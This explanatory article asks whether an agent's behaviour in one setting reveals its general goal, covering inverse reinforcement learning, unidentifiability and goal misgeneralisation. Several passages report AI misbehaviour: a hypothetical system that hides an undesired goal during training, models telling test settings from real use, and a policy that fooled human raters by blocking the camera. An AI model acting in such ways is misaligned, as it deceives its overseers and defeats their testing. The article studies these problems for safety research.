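# Does a learned agent's behaviour in one environment show what it wants in general?

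## What is the difference between wanting something here and wanting it in general?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that collects empty cans, or a language model that edits files on a computer. Many agents learn how to act through training rather than from rules written by a programmer, and a trained agent often behaves as if it had a goal. But several goals can produce the same actions in the setting where the agent is observed and different actions elsewhere. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, therefore ask how much an agent's behaviour in one setting reveals about what it would pursue in others. The problem is older than AI, since economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and a psychologist may try to work out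 a mouse's motives from its path through a maze.

Here, an agent "wants" a coin if the objective of getting the coin explains and predicts its actions better than rival objectives do. This makes no claim about experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar standard, under which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs that task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It says an agent has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. A thermostat meets the looser standard but not the stricter one. Whether every agent has a general goal, even in the looser sense, is disputed.

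### Environments, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes the process as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and is in a new state. The chapter defines the environment as everything outside the agent, including even a robot's own motors, because the agent cannot change them at will.

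Sutton and Barto treat rewards as coming from the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) leaves the reward out and defines the environment as the possible states, the available actions, and the rules by which actions change the state. This definition is more useful when the reward is unknown, because an observer can hold the environment fixed and ask which rewards would explain the behaviour.

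A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In many current agents, that rule is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A reward function assigns a score to states or actions, and training uses those scores to adjust the policy. As Sutton and Barto explain in the textbook's *Introduction*, if low reward follows an action, the learning process may change the policy to select a different action in that situation in future. Over many trials, the policy comes to favour actions that score well. After training, the reward is usually no longer used, but the policy still turns observations into actions.

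### A corridor with a coin

For example, an agent might be trained in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 1, and a coin always lies in cell 5. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, and a run ends when it reaches cell 5. After training, the agent goes right four times and reaches the coin.

The agent's goal could plausibly be "get the coin" or "reach the right end". The first corresponds to a reward function that gives one point for entering the coin's cell, and the second to one that gives one point for entering cell 5. Suppose, as is usual, that later rewards count for less, say by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. Under either function, walking straight to cell 5 earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, while taking one step back along the way means six moves and earns about 0.59. Every route earns the same under both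 functions because the coin in this corridor is in cell 5.

If the coin is now in cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3, the goal "get the coin" requires a step to the left, while "reach the right end" requires a step to the right.

More footage of the original corridor cannot settle which of these the agent would do. By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the new evidence. In the original corridor that ratio is always one, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour there. This holds however skilled or clumsy the agent is, provided its mistakes depend only on the rewards at stake. An observer who starts out thinking "get the coin" is three times as likely as "reach the right end" will still think so after a thousand recordings. Statisticians call this unidentifiability, meaning that several hypotheses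 fit the data equally well and no amount of the same data can distinguish between them.

One film of the altered corridor is far stronger evidence. If an agent of either kind makes its preferred first move 95 times in 100, a coin-seeker is 19 times as likely as an end-seeker to step left, so seeing that step raises the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker from 3 to 1 up to 57 to 1. Other goals remain possible, since an agent that wants to touch anything yellow would also step left towards a yellow coin. The earlier footage was still useful because it ruled out "stay put", "keep to the left end" and any other goal that prescribes moves other than those filmed in the original corridor.

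In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this contrast formally. They call each arrangement of an environment a level, and they compare a true goal with a proxy, a different goal that favours much the same behaviour in training. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. With "reach the right end" as the proxy, the altered corridor distinguishes them and the original does not. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because Abdel Sadek and colleagues are concerned with whether training in a level could ever discourage pursuit of the proxy, and in the original corridor it never could.

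They also use levels to describe distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it meets later. In the shift that concerns them, distinguishing levels make up a small share of training and a larger share of what the agent meets afterwards. In the worst case, that share is close to zero in training and close to one in use. An agent trained only in the original corridor and then used in buildings where coins lie anywhere is close to this worst case.

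The observer of the original corridor does not know one of the agent's dispositions, a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has that disposition even if nothing ever strikes it. Similarly, a coin-seeking agent is disposed to turn left for a coin on its left, even though that situation never arises in the original corridor.

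The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, rejects the definition of a disposition as simply what a thing would do if the conditions arose, calling that analysis "Simple indeed – but false". Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it, and many philosophers would still call the glass fragile. Similarly, an agent can have a tendency that something in its surroundings keeps from showing.

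### Four things that people call "the goal"

Discussions of what an AI system is "trying to do" often slide between four different things.

| | What it is | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers want the agent to achieve | Fetch the coin, wherever it lies |
| Training reward | The score that drives changes to the policy during training | One point for entering the coin's cell |
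| Goal in one environment | Any objective that accounts for the agent's behaviour in that setting | "Get the coin" and "reach the right end" both qualify |
| General goal | The objective, or stable set of priorities, that accounts for behaviour across settings, including ones nobody has observed | Not known from the original corridor |

The training reward can differ from the intended goal. Suppose the designers find coins awkward to detect and instead give the point for pressure on the floor of cell 5. Reaching the right end now earns the point with or without a coin, so an agent that ignores coins is doing exactly what it was rewarded for. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its scores don't match its designers' preferences. In one case they describe, human raters were training a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to put the claw between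 the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters, and they rewarded it.

Even a faithful reward does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended general goal. In the table's version of the corridor, the agent earns the point for the coin, but one that has learned to run to the right end still collects every point. Shah, Varma and colleagues single out this case, in which the designers specified the task correctly and the agent learned something else that happened to coincide with it.

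Published terms do not always distinguish between these. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward the agent appears to maximise in a new environment its "behavioral objective". *CoinRun* (2023) follows them and adds that the behavioural objective must also fit what the agent does in the training environments. Their "intended objective" matches the designers' wishes only where the reward captures those wishes.

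An older scheme from researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, reported by Analytics India Magazine, separates the wishes from the reward. It distinguishes an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). Behaviour needs to be divided further, because all observed behaviour comes from particular environments.

An agent's general goal can be a set of concerns that it brings to every task, alongside the task's own goal. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but throughout the day the person also cares about staying healthy, staying solvent and not breaking the law. Amin and colleagues write the reward in each task as the sum of a term that changes from task to task and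 a term that stays the same. Under this model, the way someone parks a car reflects both terms together. A driver who parks neatly may care about other road users, or may care only about parking, and an observer can tell which when the only free space would box in a neighbour.

### Means, ends and mistakes

An agent pursues an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. Sutton and Barto describe a man named Phil who makes breakfast by walking to the cupboard, opening it, taking out the cereal and fetching a spoon. Grasping the spoon is an instrumental goal, a means to eating. In a familiar kitchen, an observer would find it hard to tell the two kinds of goal apart, since someone who wanted spoons for their own sake would also reach for one.

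The corridor can show the difference. If there is a locked gate between cells 4 and 5 and a key in cell 3, an agent that wants the coin will pick up the key on its way. We can then unlock the gate, leave the coin in cell 5, move the key to cell 1 and start the agent in cell 3. An agent that wanted the key only as a means will go right, while one that has come to value keys for themselves will go left. Training can produce the second kind of agent even if nobody rewards keys, because every successful run in the locked corridor included picking one up. Sutton and Barto warn of a related danger in rewarding the means directly, which is that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

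An agent in a new setting can also fail without revealing any other goal. Suppose it misses the coin in the altered corridor. It may have walked straight to cell 5, or shuffled between cells 3 and 4 until time ran out. Ngo and colleagues would call the shuffling capability misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent has stopped acting competently. The straight walk is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues something other than the goal it was trained for. Nothing inside the agent need have changed between the two corridors, since "reach the right end" may have described it all along.

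The two failures need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans by using one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions should stop the shuffling, but if the scoring model is at fault, they make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. The risks also differ. Langosco and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, point out that an incompetent agent may cause accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

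A different goal is not always easy to distinguish from a lack of ability. Perhaps the agent walks right because it never learned to recognise a coin anywhere except against the end wall, which seems as much a failure of perception as a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues say an agent has a wrong goal only if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if a little further training quickly gets it to do the task well.

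### Tested in one place, used in another

The difference between a goal in one environment and a general goal matters in practice because developers test AI systems in some settings and people use them in others. A test cannot distinguish a well-behaved system from a badly behaved one if both would pass it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme version with two hypothetical systems. One does what its designers intend. The other pursues some undesired goal and is smart enough to know that its trainers will penalise it for acting against their intentions. The two behave identically during training, so the designers cannot tell from that behaviour which one they have.

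Such a system would need to know when it is being observed, and models can already sometimes tell. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real-world use, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Whether a situation is a test is then another feature of the environment, like the position of the coin, but one that testers find hard to vary.

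One response is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations with earlier models, stripped of identifying details. Testers cut each conversation off partway, have the new model write the next reply, and check it for problems. The method is hardest to apply when the model uses outside tools, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding files or accounts that have since changed. If future users make roughly the same kinds of requests as past users, the method forecasts the model's behaviour without a theory of what the model wants. In situations without precedent, testers have to extrapolate, and their predictions depend on which of the goals that fit the model's past behaviour they take to be its general one.

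## Can a reward function be recovered from behaviour in one environment, or in several?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goal mathematically from its behaviour. An observer starts with a policy and an environment and looks for the reward function that the agent is pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to train a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces its roots to a question that Kalman raised in control theory in 1964 and to economics in the 1970s. In most of this literature the agent is a person and the observer is a machine that should learn from them, but the mathematics is the same when a person observes a machine.

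Ng and Russell characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. In each state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much discounted future reward as any other action would. Each of these requirements is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal when no action earns any reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find that function efficiently, but nothing in the behaviour indicates that it is the agent's own.

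The choice of reward function matters once the environment changes because, as Cao and colleagues point out, predicting what the agent will do there requires knowing which reward it is pursuing.

### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh distinguish three sources of ambiguity. The first is the constant reward function, which gives every state the same score and therefore makes every policy optimal. The second is a change of units. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's best policies unchanged in every possible environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same priorities as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The third is the environment, which may never include a situation where two candidate rewards call for different actions. In the original corridor, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" always called for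 the same actions.

A change of units is harmless. The constant reward is a bigger problem, because an indifferent agent might do anything, including act in every test as if it cared about something. Amin and Singh therefore use a slightly weaker standard, under which a method succeeds if it recovers the reward of every agent that is not indifferent, up to a choice of units. Any ambiguity that remains under this standard comes from having too few experiments.

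In one example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x runs that way. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right and how rewarding y is. In one layout, the agent's choices show that it prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

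Amin and Singh then imagine an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states by choosing where every action leads. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament, pairing the states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. An agent that stays values its state at least as much as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs in a round, and each round halves the number of candidates until only the best state is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

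For every other state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best. The next gamble has worse odds if the agent accepts and better odds if it refuses. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1 per cent of the scale, about 27 environments would be enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

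Few real experimenters have that much control over the environment, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. The agent's reward was 10 for one square, 1 for five others and 0 for the rest. With a single maze, the best standard method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

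### An agent that sometimes picks the worse option

The agents discussed so far always take a best action. A little randomness helps the observer, because how often an agent picks a worse action indicates how much worse that action is. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a method built on this idea as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

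An entropy-regularised agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that action's total discounted value. For such an agent, Cao and colleagues derived a formula for every reward function that fits an observed policy:

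r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that doing so leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the corridor. The function v gives the total value the agent can expect from each state onwards. Behaviour in one environment does not determine v, because every choice of v yields a reward that fits that behaviour.

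Suppose an agent lives in two states, A and B, and has two buttons, "stay" and "move". The discount factor is 0.5, and in both states the agent presses each button half the time. If v is zero in both states, the formula gives a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69, for every press. Under this flat reward nothing is better than anything else, so the agent picks at random. But if v is 0 in A and 1 in B, the formula gives an uneven reward that fits the behaviour exactly as well:

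| | Press "stay" | Press "move" |
|---|---|---|
| In state A | −0.69 | −1.19 |
| In state B | −0.19 | 0.31 |

Under the uneven reward, being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. Because B is one step away, discounting reduces that advantage to 0.5. But in each state, the button that leads to B gives exactly 0.5 less reward than the other button, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Swapping the buttons' effects means that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. If the agent knows about the swap, it still presses each button half the time with the flat reward. With the uneven reward, the button that leads to B now gives 0.5 more reward than the other button instead of 0.5 less, and B is still worth 1 more than A. The total advantage is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the agent presses the button that leads to B with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent of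 the time, whichever state it is in.

The swapped environment separates these two candidates and also lets an observer calculate the difference v(B) − v(A). For any reward that fits the original behaviour, this difference equals the log odds of choosing B after the swap, which the observer can calculate from the new frequencies. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown.

Changing the agent's patience would also work. With the original buttons, an agent that had the uneven reward and cared only about its next payment would head for A about 62 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues show that when an agent faces a deadline, the way its choices change as time runs out can be enough to recover the reward, provided the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth.

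An assumption about the form of the reward can sometimes replace a second environment. If rewards depend only on the state and not on the button, both buttons must give the same reward within each state. This rules out the uneven reward and leaves only the flat one, up to a constant. Behaviour can refute the assumption. For example, if the agent pressed "stay" 60 per cent of the time in both states, a reward based only on states would have to make A more valuable than B and B more valuable than A. But behaviour consistent with the assumption does not confirm it, since the agent with the uneven reward also behaves consistently with it.

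### How different must two environments be?

Cao and colleagues prove that an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour in two environments determines its reward, up to a constant, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in the discount factor. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a condition that a computer can easily check.

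Each environment has its own unknown v, so if there are |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown numbers. The reward is the same in both environments, and setting the two versions of Cao and colleagues' formula equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. No set of observations can fix the constant, so the most that the equations can do is determine everything else. They do so if and only if the matrix with the rows

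[ I − γ₁T₁(a)  |  I − γ₂T₂(a) ], for every action a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. Here I is the identity matrix, T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and the rank is the number of independent rows. In the two-button example the matrix has four rows and a rank of 3, exactly as the condition requires.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a way to picture how an observer can fail to recover the reward from two environments. An adjustment like the one that turned the flat reward into the uneven one changes the reward without changing the behaviour. If one such adjustment in the first environment and another in the second both turn the true reward into the same false one, the observer cannot tell the two rewards apart.

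In simulations, the condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held in all 100 trials. It also held for a pair of 100-square grids that differed only in how often the agent's moves didn't go as intended. Real data are harder to work with because an observer has to estimate both the policy and the transition probabilities. If two environments barely differ, small errors in those estimates can become large errors in the inferred reward.

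Rolland and colleagues prove that some features of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer uses, if those environments contain an exogenous variable, which is one the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. An agent that likes sunshine acts just like one that doesn't, because neither can change the weather. The difference would appear only in a different kind of environment, where the agents could change it.

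An observer who cannot fully recover the reward can sometimes still predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward that fits an agent's behaviour in two environments also predicts optimal behaviour in a third, provided that watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this with a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while outside forces make its productivity drift. The reward could not be fully recovered, because that required the matrix to have a rank of 799 and its rank was only 552. Yet the rewards that fitted behaviour at two levels of volatility also gave the right policy for a third, higher level. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, observations under four wind patterns were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other.

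The phrase "the same reward" is also ambiguous when applied to two environments. In the table, −1.19 could be the reward for pressing "move" in A or for passing from A to B, which are the same event in the original environment. After the swap, a reward for pressing the button produces the 73 per cent preference for B. If the reward is for passing between states, the old cancellation still holds and the agent presses each button half the time. Cao and colleagues recount an older result of this kind, that when rewards may depend on the state the agent reaches, some adjustments to them leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. So before applying a reward to a new environment, an observer has to decide which features of the old environment it was a reward for.

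### Learning from tasks as they come

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches the same agent in a series of tasks. Amin and colleagues split the reward into two parts, as in their example of the working day, and assume the observer knows the part specific to each task but not the part common to all tasks.

An observer who sets the tasks can vary the known part of the reward to measure the hidden part. For example, the agent might have to choose between staying in a state and leaving for a reference state worth zero. If it stays even when the task subtracts 0.3 for doing so, the hidden reward for that state must be at least 0.3. By raising or lowering this penalty, the observer can estimate the hidden reward more and more precisely, and can do so for every state at once. The number of demonstrations therefore depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of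 states.

An observer that cannot choose its tasks may never identify the hidden reward, because the same task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues instead prove a limit on the number of mistakes the observer makes. The observer keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. It makes a mistake when its behaviour falls short by more than a set tolerance, and only then does the agent demonstrate the right behaviour. Each demonstration eliminates all the candidates on one side of the centre. If the hidden reward has d unknown numbers and the tolerance is ε, the number of mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof allows at most a little over 1,000 mistakes.

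That is a guarantee about generalisation, and it holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, but it does not limit when the mistakes happen. A thousand correct forecasts in familiar tasks do not reduce the number of mistakes still allowed, so a good record can still be followed by an error in the next unfamiliar task.

### What if the agent is bad at getting what it wants?

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or errs only at random and in a known way. People also make systematic mistakes, such as planning badly or giving too much weight to losses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer if the agent's rationality is also unknown. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's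 biases. The observer sees only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy.

They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

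In everyday life, we can learn what Alice wants by watching her in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this works because we already make many assumptions about how people think. Without any such assumptions, a record of what she does in every environment is just a longer policy, and every reward function can still produce it when combined with some planner.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. Another combines a reward of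 1 for whatever the agent does with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. A believable account of a person would have to specify their biases in detail, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

A separate problem is that opposite reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If Alice loves money and plays well, her behaviour also fits an Alice who hates money and always makes the choice that is worst by her own preferences. The second description needs hardly any extra code, so preferring the simpler one barely helps to choose between them.

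One reply is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the believable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence such as disagreements between and within cultures about what counts as rational. Another reply is that if a person's behaviour really does come from something like a planner and a reward in the brain, the shortest program for the behaviour might well include them. The believable pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but so would the pair with reversed signs.

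Another objection is that the argument would also imply that the laws of physics cannot be discovered, which few people believe. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, but someone could equally put everything into a "law" that lists what happens. A defender of the argument could reply that simplicity alone may not settle that division either, and that the wrong division does more harm when a machine is going to act on the reward it has inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about this harm, because a machine that pursued the reversed reward would work against the person it was meant to help.

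This ambiguity matters less for forecasting. An Alice who loves money and plays well will do the same thing in every situation as an Alice who hates money and always does the opposite of what would serve her aims, so a forecaster need not choose between them unless someone is about to correct Alice's mistakes. The absurd pairs of planner and reward also look better than they should because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. If the observer has seen only part of it, a list of past actions doesn't predict the rest, while a believable planner and reward may predict it well.

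Learning the planner from data also requires some assumption about it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person uses the same planner in every task. This alone does not avoid the impossibility result, so the paper adds a weaker version of the usual assumption that people are rational apart from random noise. The resulting method "does not obviously fail due to an impossibility result". This is a modest claim, but it shows that little extra structure might be needed.

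Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we should add assumptions, and they note that people must already share some, since they often agree about what others want. They also consider looking inside the agent. If we could read Alice's decision procedure and found that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean. In a comment on a post by Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes similarly asked whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without some rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off it.

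### Does the agent work out afresh what to do?

The recovery results above also assume that an agent has one fixed reward function and works out afresh how best to pursue it each time its environment changes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not fit this idealised model, and that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function.

Observers can partly test whether an agent has one fixed reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no single reward fits the behaviour in both environments, and the two buttons can produce such a case. An observer can add the logarithm of the odds that the agent presses "stay" in A to the same quantity for B. Any extra value of being in B raises the log odds of "stay" in one state and lowers them equally in the other, so it cancels out of the total both before and after the swap. An agent with one fixed reward must therefore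 have the same total in both environments. If the agent pressed each button half the time before the swap, its total was zero. If it presses "stay" 73 per cent of the time in both states after the swap, its total is 2, and no fixed reward can explain the change.

However, an agent can pass this test without working out what to do in the new environment. Suppose a network learned to head for B in the original environment by pressing "move" in A and "stay" in B about 73 per cent of the time. Its weights are fixed after training, and nothing in its input indicates that someone has swapped the buttons, so it keeps pressing the same ones, which now take it to A most of the time. The totals match, and the two environments differ enough to meet Rolland and colleagues' condition, so the observer recovers a reward that is unique up to a constant. This reward is for pressing "move" in A and "stay"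 in B, regardless of where they lead.

The same thing happens with any fixed habit. If v is zero everywhere, Cao and colleagues' formula reduces to r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which rewards each action according to how often the agent already takes it. This reward function fits an unchanging policy in every environment with the same states and actions. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pair, in which the agent gets a reward for whatever it does. It predicts the frozen network's behaviour perfectly, but its predictions would be wrong if further training taught the network to reach B again with the swapped buttons.

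Many trained agents probably fall somewhere between following a fixed habit and replanning completely. A network that sees a picture of a maze may find new routes when the walls move, but have no way of noticing that its controls work differently. Even an agent that replans completely will press the wrong buttons until it discovers that the controls have been swapped. An agent that heads for A may therefore want to be in A, or it may still want B and have an outdated belief about how to get there.

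## If the goal is known, can behaviour elsewhere be predicted?

An observer who knows an agent's goal can still predict its behaviour wrongly if the agent has mistaken beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a motorway as the delivery address. Someone who knew the goal but had not seen the map would have predicted a safe delivery.

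In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer in this position can predict. They assume the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, which removes the reward ambiguity found in inverse reinforcement learning. They also assume that the agent always picks the action it expects to be best, and that it has learned exactly what its actions lead to in the environment where the observer watched it. The only thing the observer does not know is what the agent expects in environments that work differently.

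### Beliefs as a causal model

A structural causal model describes how an environment works. It lists the environment's variables, gives a rule for calculating each one from other variables and hidden factors, and assigns probabilities to the hidden factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. In Levine's example, smoke is evidence of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not start a fire.

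Bellot and colleagues use one causal model for the real environment and another for the agent's world model. They define a belief as any probability that follows from the world model, such as an 80 per cent chance that a certain decision will have a certain result. The world model only has to account for the agent's choices, and need not correspond to anything a researcher could find inside the network.

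An agent is called grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision it could make there. This might be a reasonable assumption about an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. The observer also needs to know those results, so the agent must have tried every decision at least occasionally.

Grounding covers the environment as it was during observation. Two world models can match perfectly on that environment and still give different predictions for an intervention on another part of it.

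### One goal, two opposite choices

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is to keep as many patients healthy as possible. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, and on hidden factors such as fitness. These factors divide the patients into five equally common types. The AI is grounded in its usual clinic, where treatment 1 keeps 60 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 0 keeps 40 per cent, so it chooses treatment 1.

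A new clinic gives every patient a second drug that holds blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two world models, A and B, that both fit everything the observer saw in the usual clinic. Each cell lists the result of treatment 0 first and the result of treatment 1 second.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual clinic (both models) | New clinic, model A | New clinic, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
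| 1 | Level 1 | Ill, healthy | Ill, healthy | Ill, healthy |
| 2 | Level 0 | Ill, healthy | Ill, ill | Healthy, ill |
| 3 | Level 0 | Healthy, ill | Ill, healthy | Healthy, ill |
| 4 | Level 1 | Healthy, healthy | Healthy, healthy | Healthy, healthy |
| 5 | Level 0 | Ill, ill | Ill, healthy | Healthy, ill |
| Share healthy | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

With model A, the AI expects treatment 1 to do better in the new clinic (0.8 versus 0.2). With model B, it expects treatment 0 to do better (0.8 versus 0.4). The goal and the whole record of past behaviour are the same in both cases.

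An observer who saw the AI switch to treatment 0 might conclude that it no longer cared about health, when it was pursuing health with model B. Medical research on the second drug would show which treatment works better in the new clinic, but not which one the AI believes works better. The AI acts on that belief, which it formed without any experience in the new clinic.

### What can the observer rule out?

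The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between the results the agent expects from them in the new environment. In the medical example, it is the share of patients the AI expects to be healthy under one treatment minus the share it expects under the other. The gap is positive if the AI prefers the first treatment and negative if it prefers the second.

An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative has a positive gap over it in every world model that fits the observations. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

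To find the smallest possible gap, we can split the patients by their usual blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 are already at level 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 keeps both types healthy (0.4 of all patients), while treatment 0 keeps only type 4 healthy (0.2). The other three types make up 0.6 of patients, and nobody has seen how they fare at level 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, they would all be ill under it and healthy under treatment 0, so the gap would be 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, as in model B. In the worst case for treatment 0, its gap over treatment 1 would be 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

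Both bounds are negative, so each treatment is worse than the other in some model that fits the observations, and the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The observations still narrow the possible range of treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for cases like this one, where the agent decides without any information about the individual patient:

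smallest gap = H(d) − H(d\*) − (1 − p)

Here p is the share of observed patients who already had the blood pressure that the new clinic imposes. H(d) is the share of all patients who had that blood pressure and were healthy under treatment d, and H(d\*) is the same share for the alternative, d\*. Bellot and colleagues prove a version that also covers agents with information about each case and interventions on several variables at once. Their test is exact because the observer can rule out d\* if the smallest gap is positive, and if no decision passes the test, there are always compatible world models that differ on each choice.

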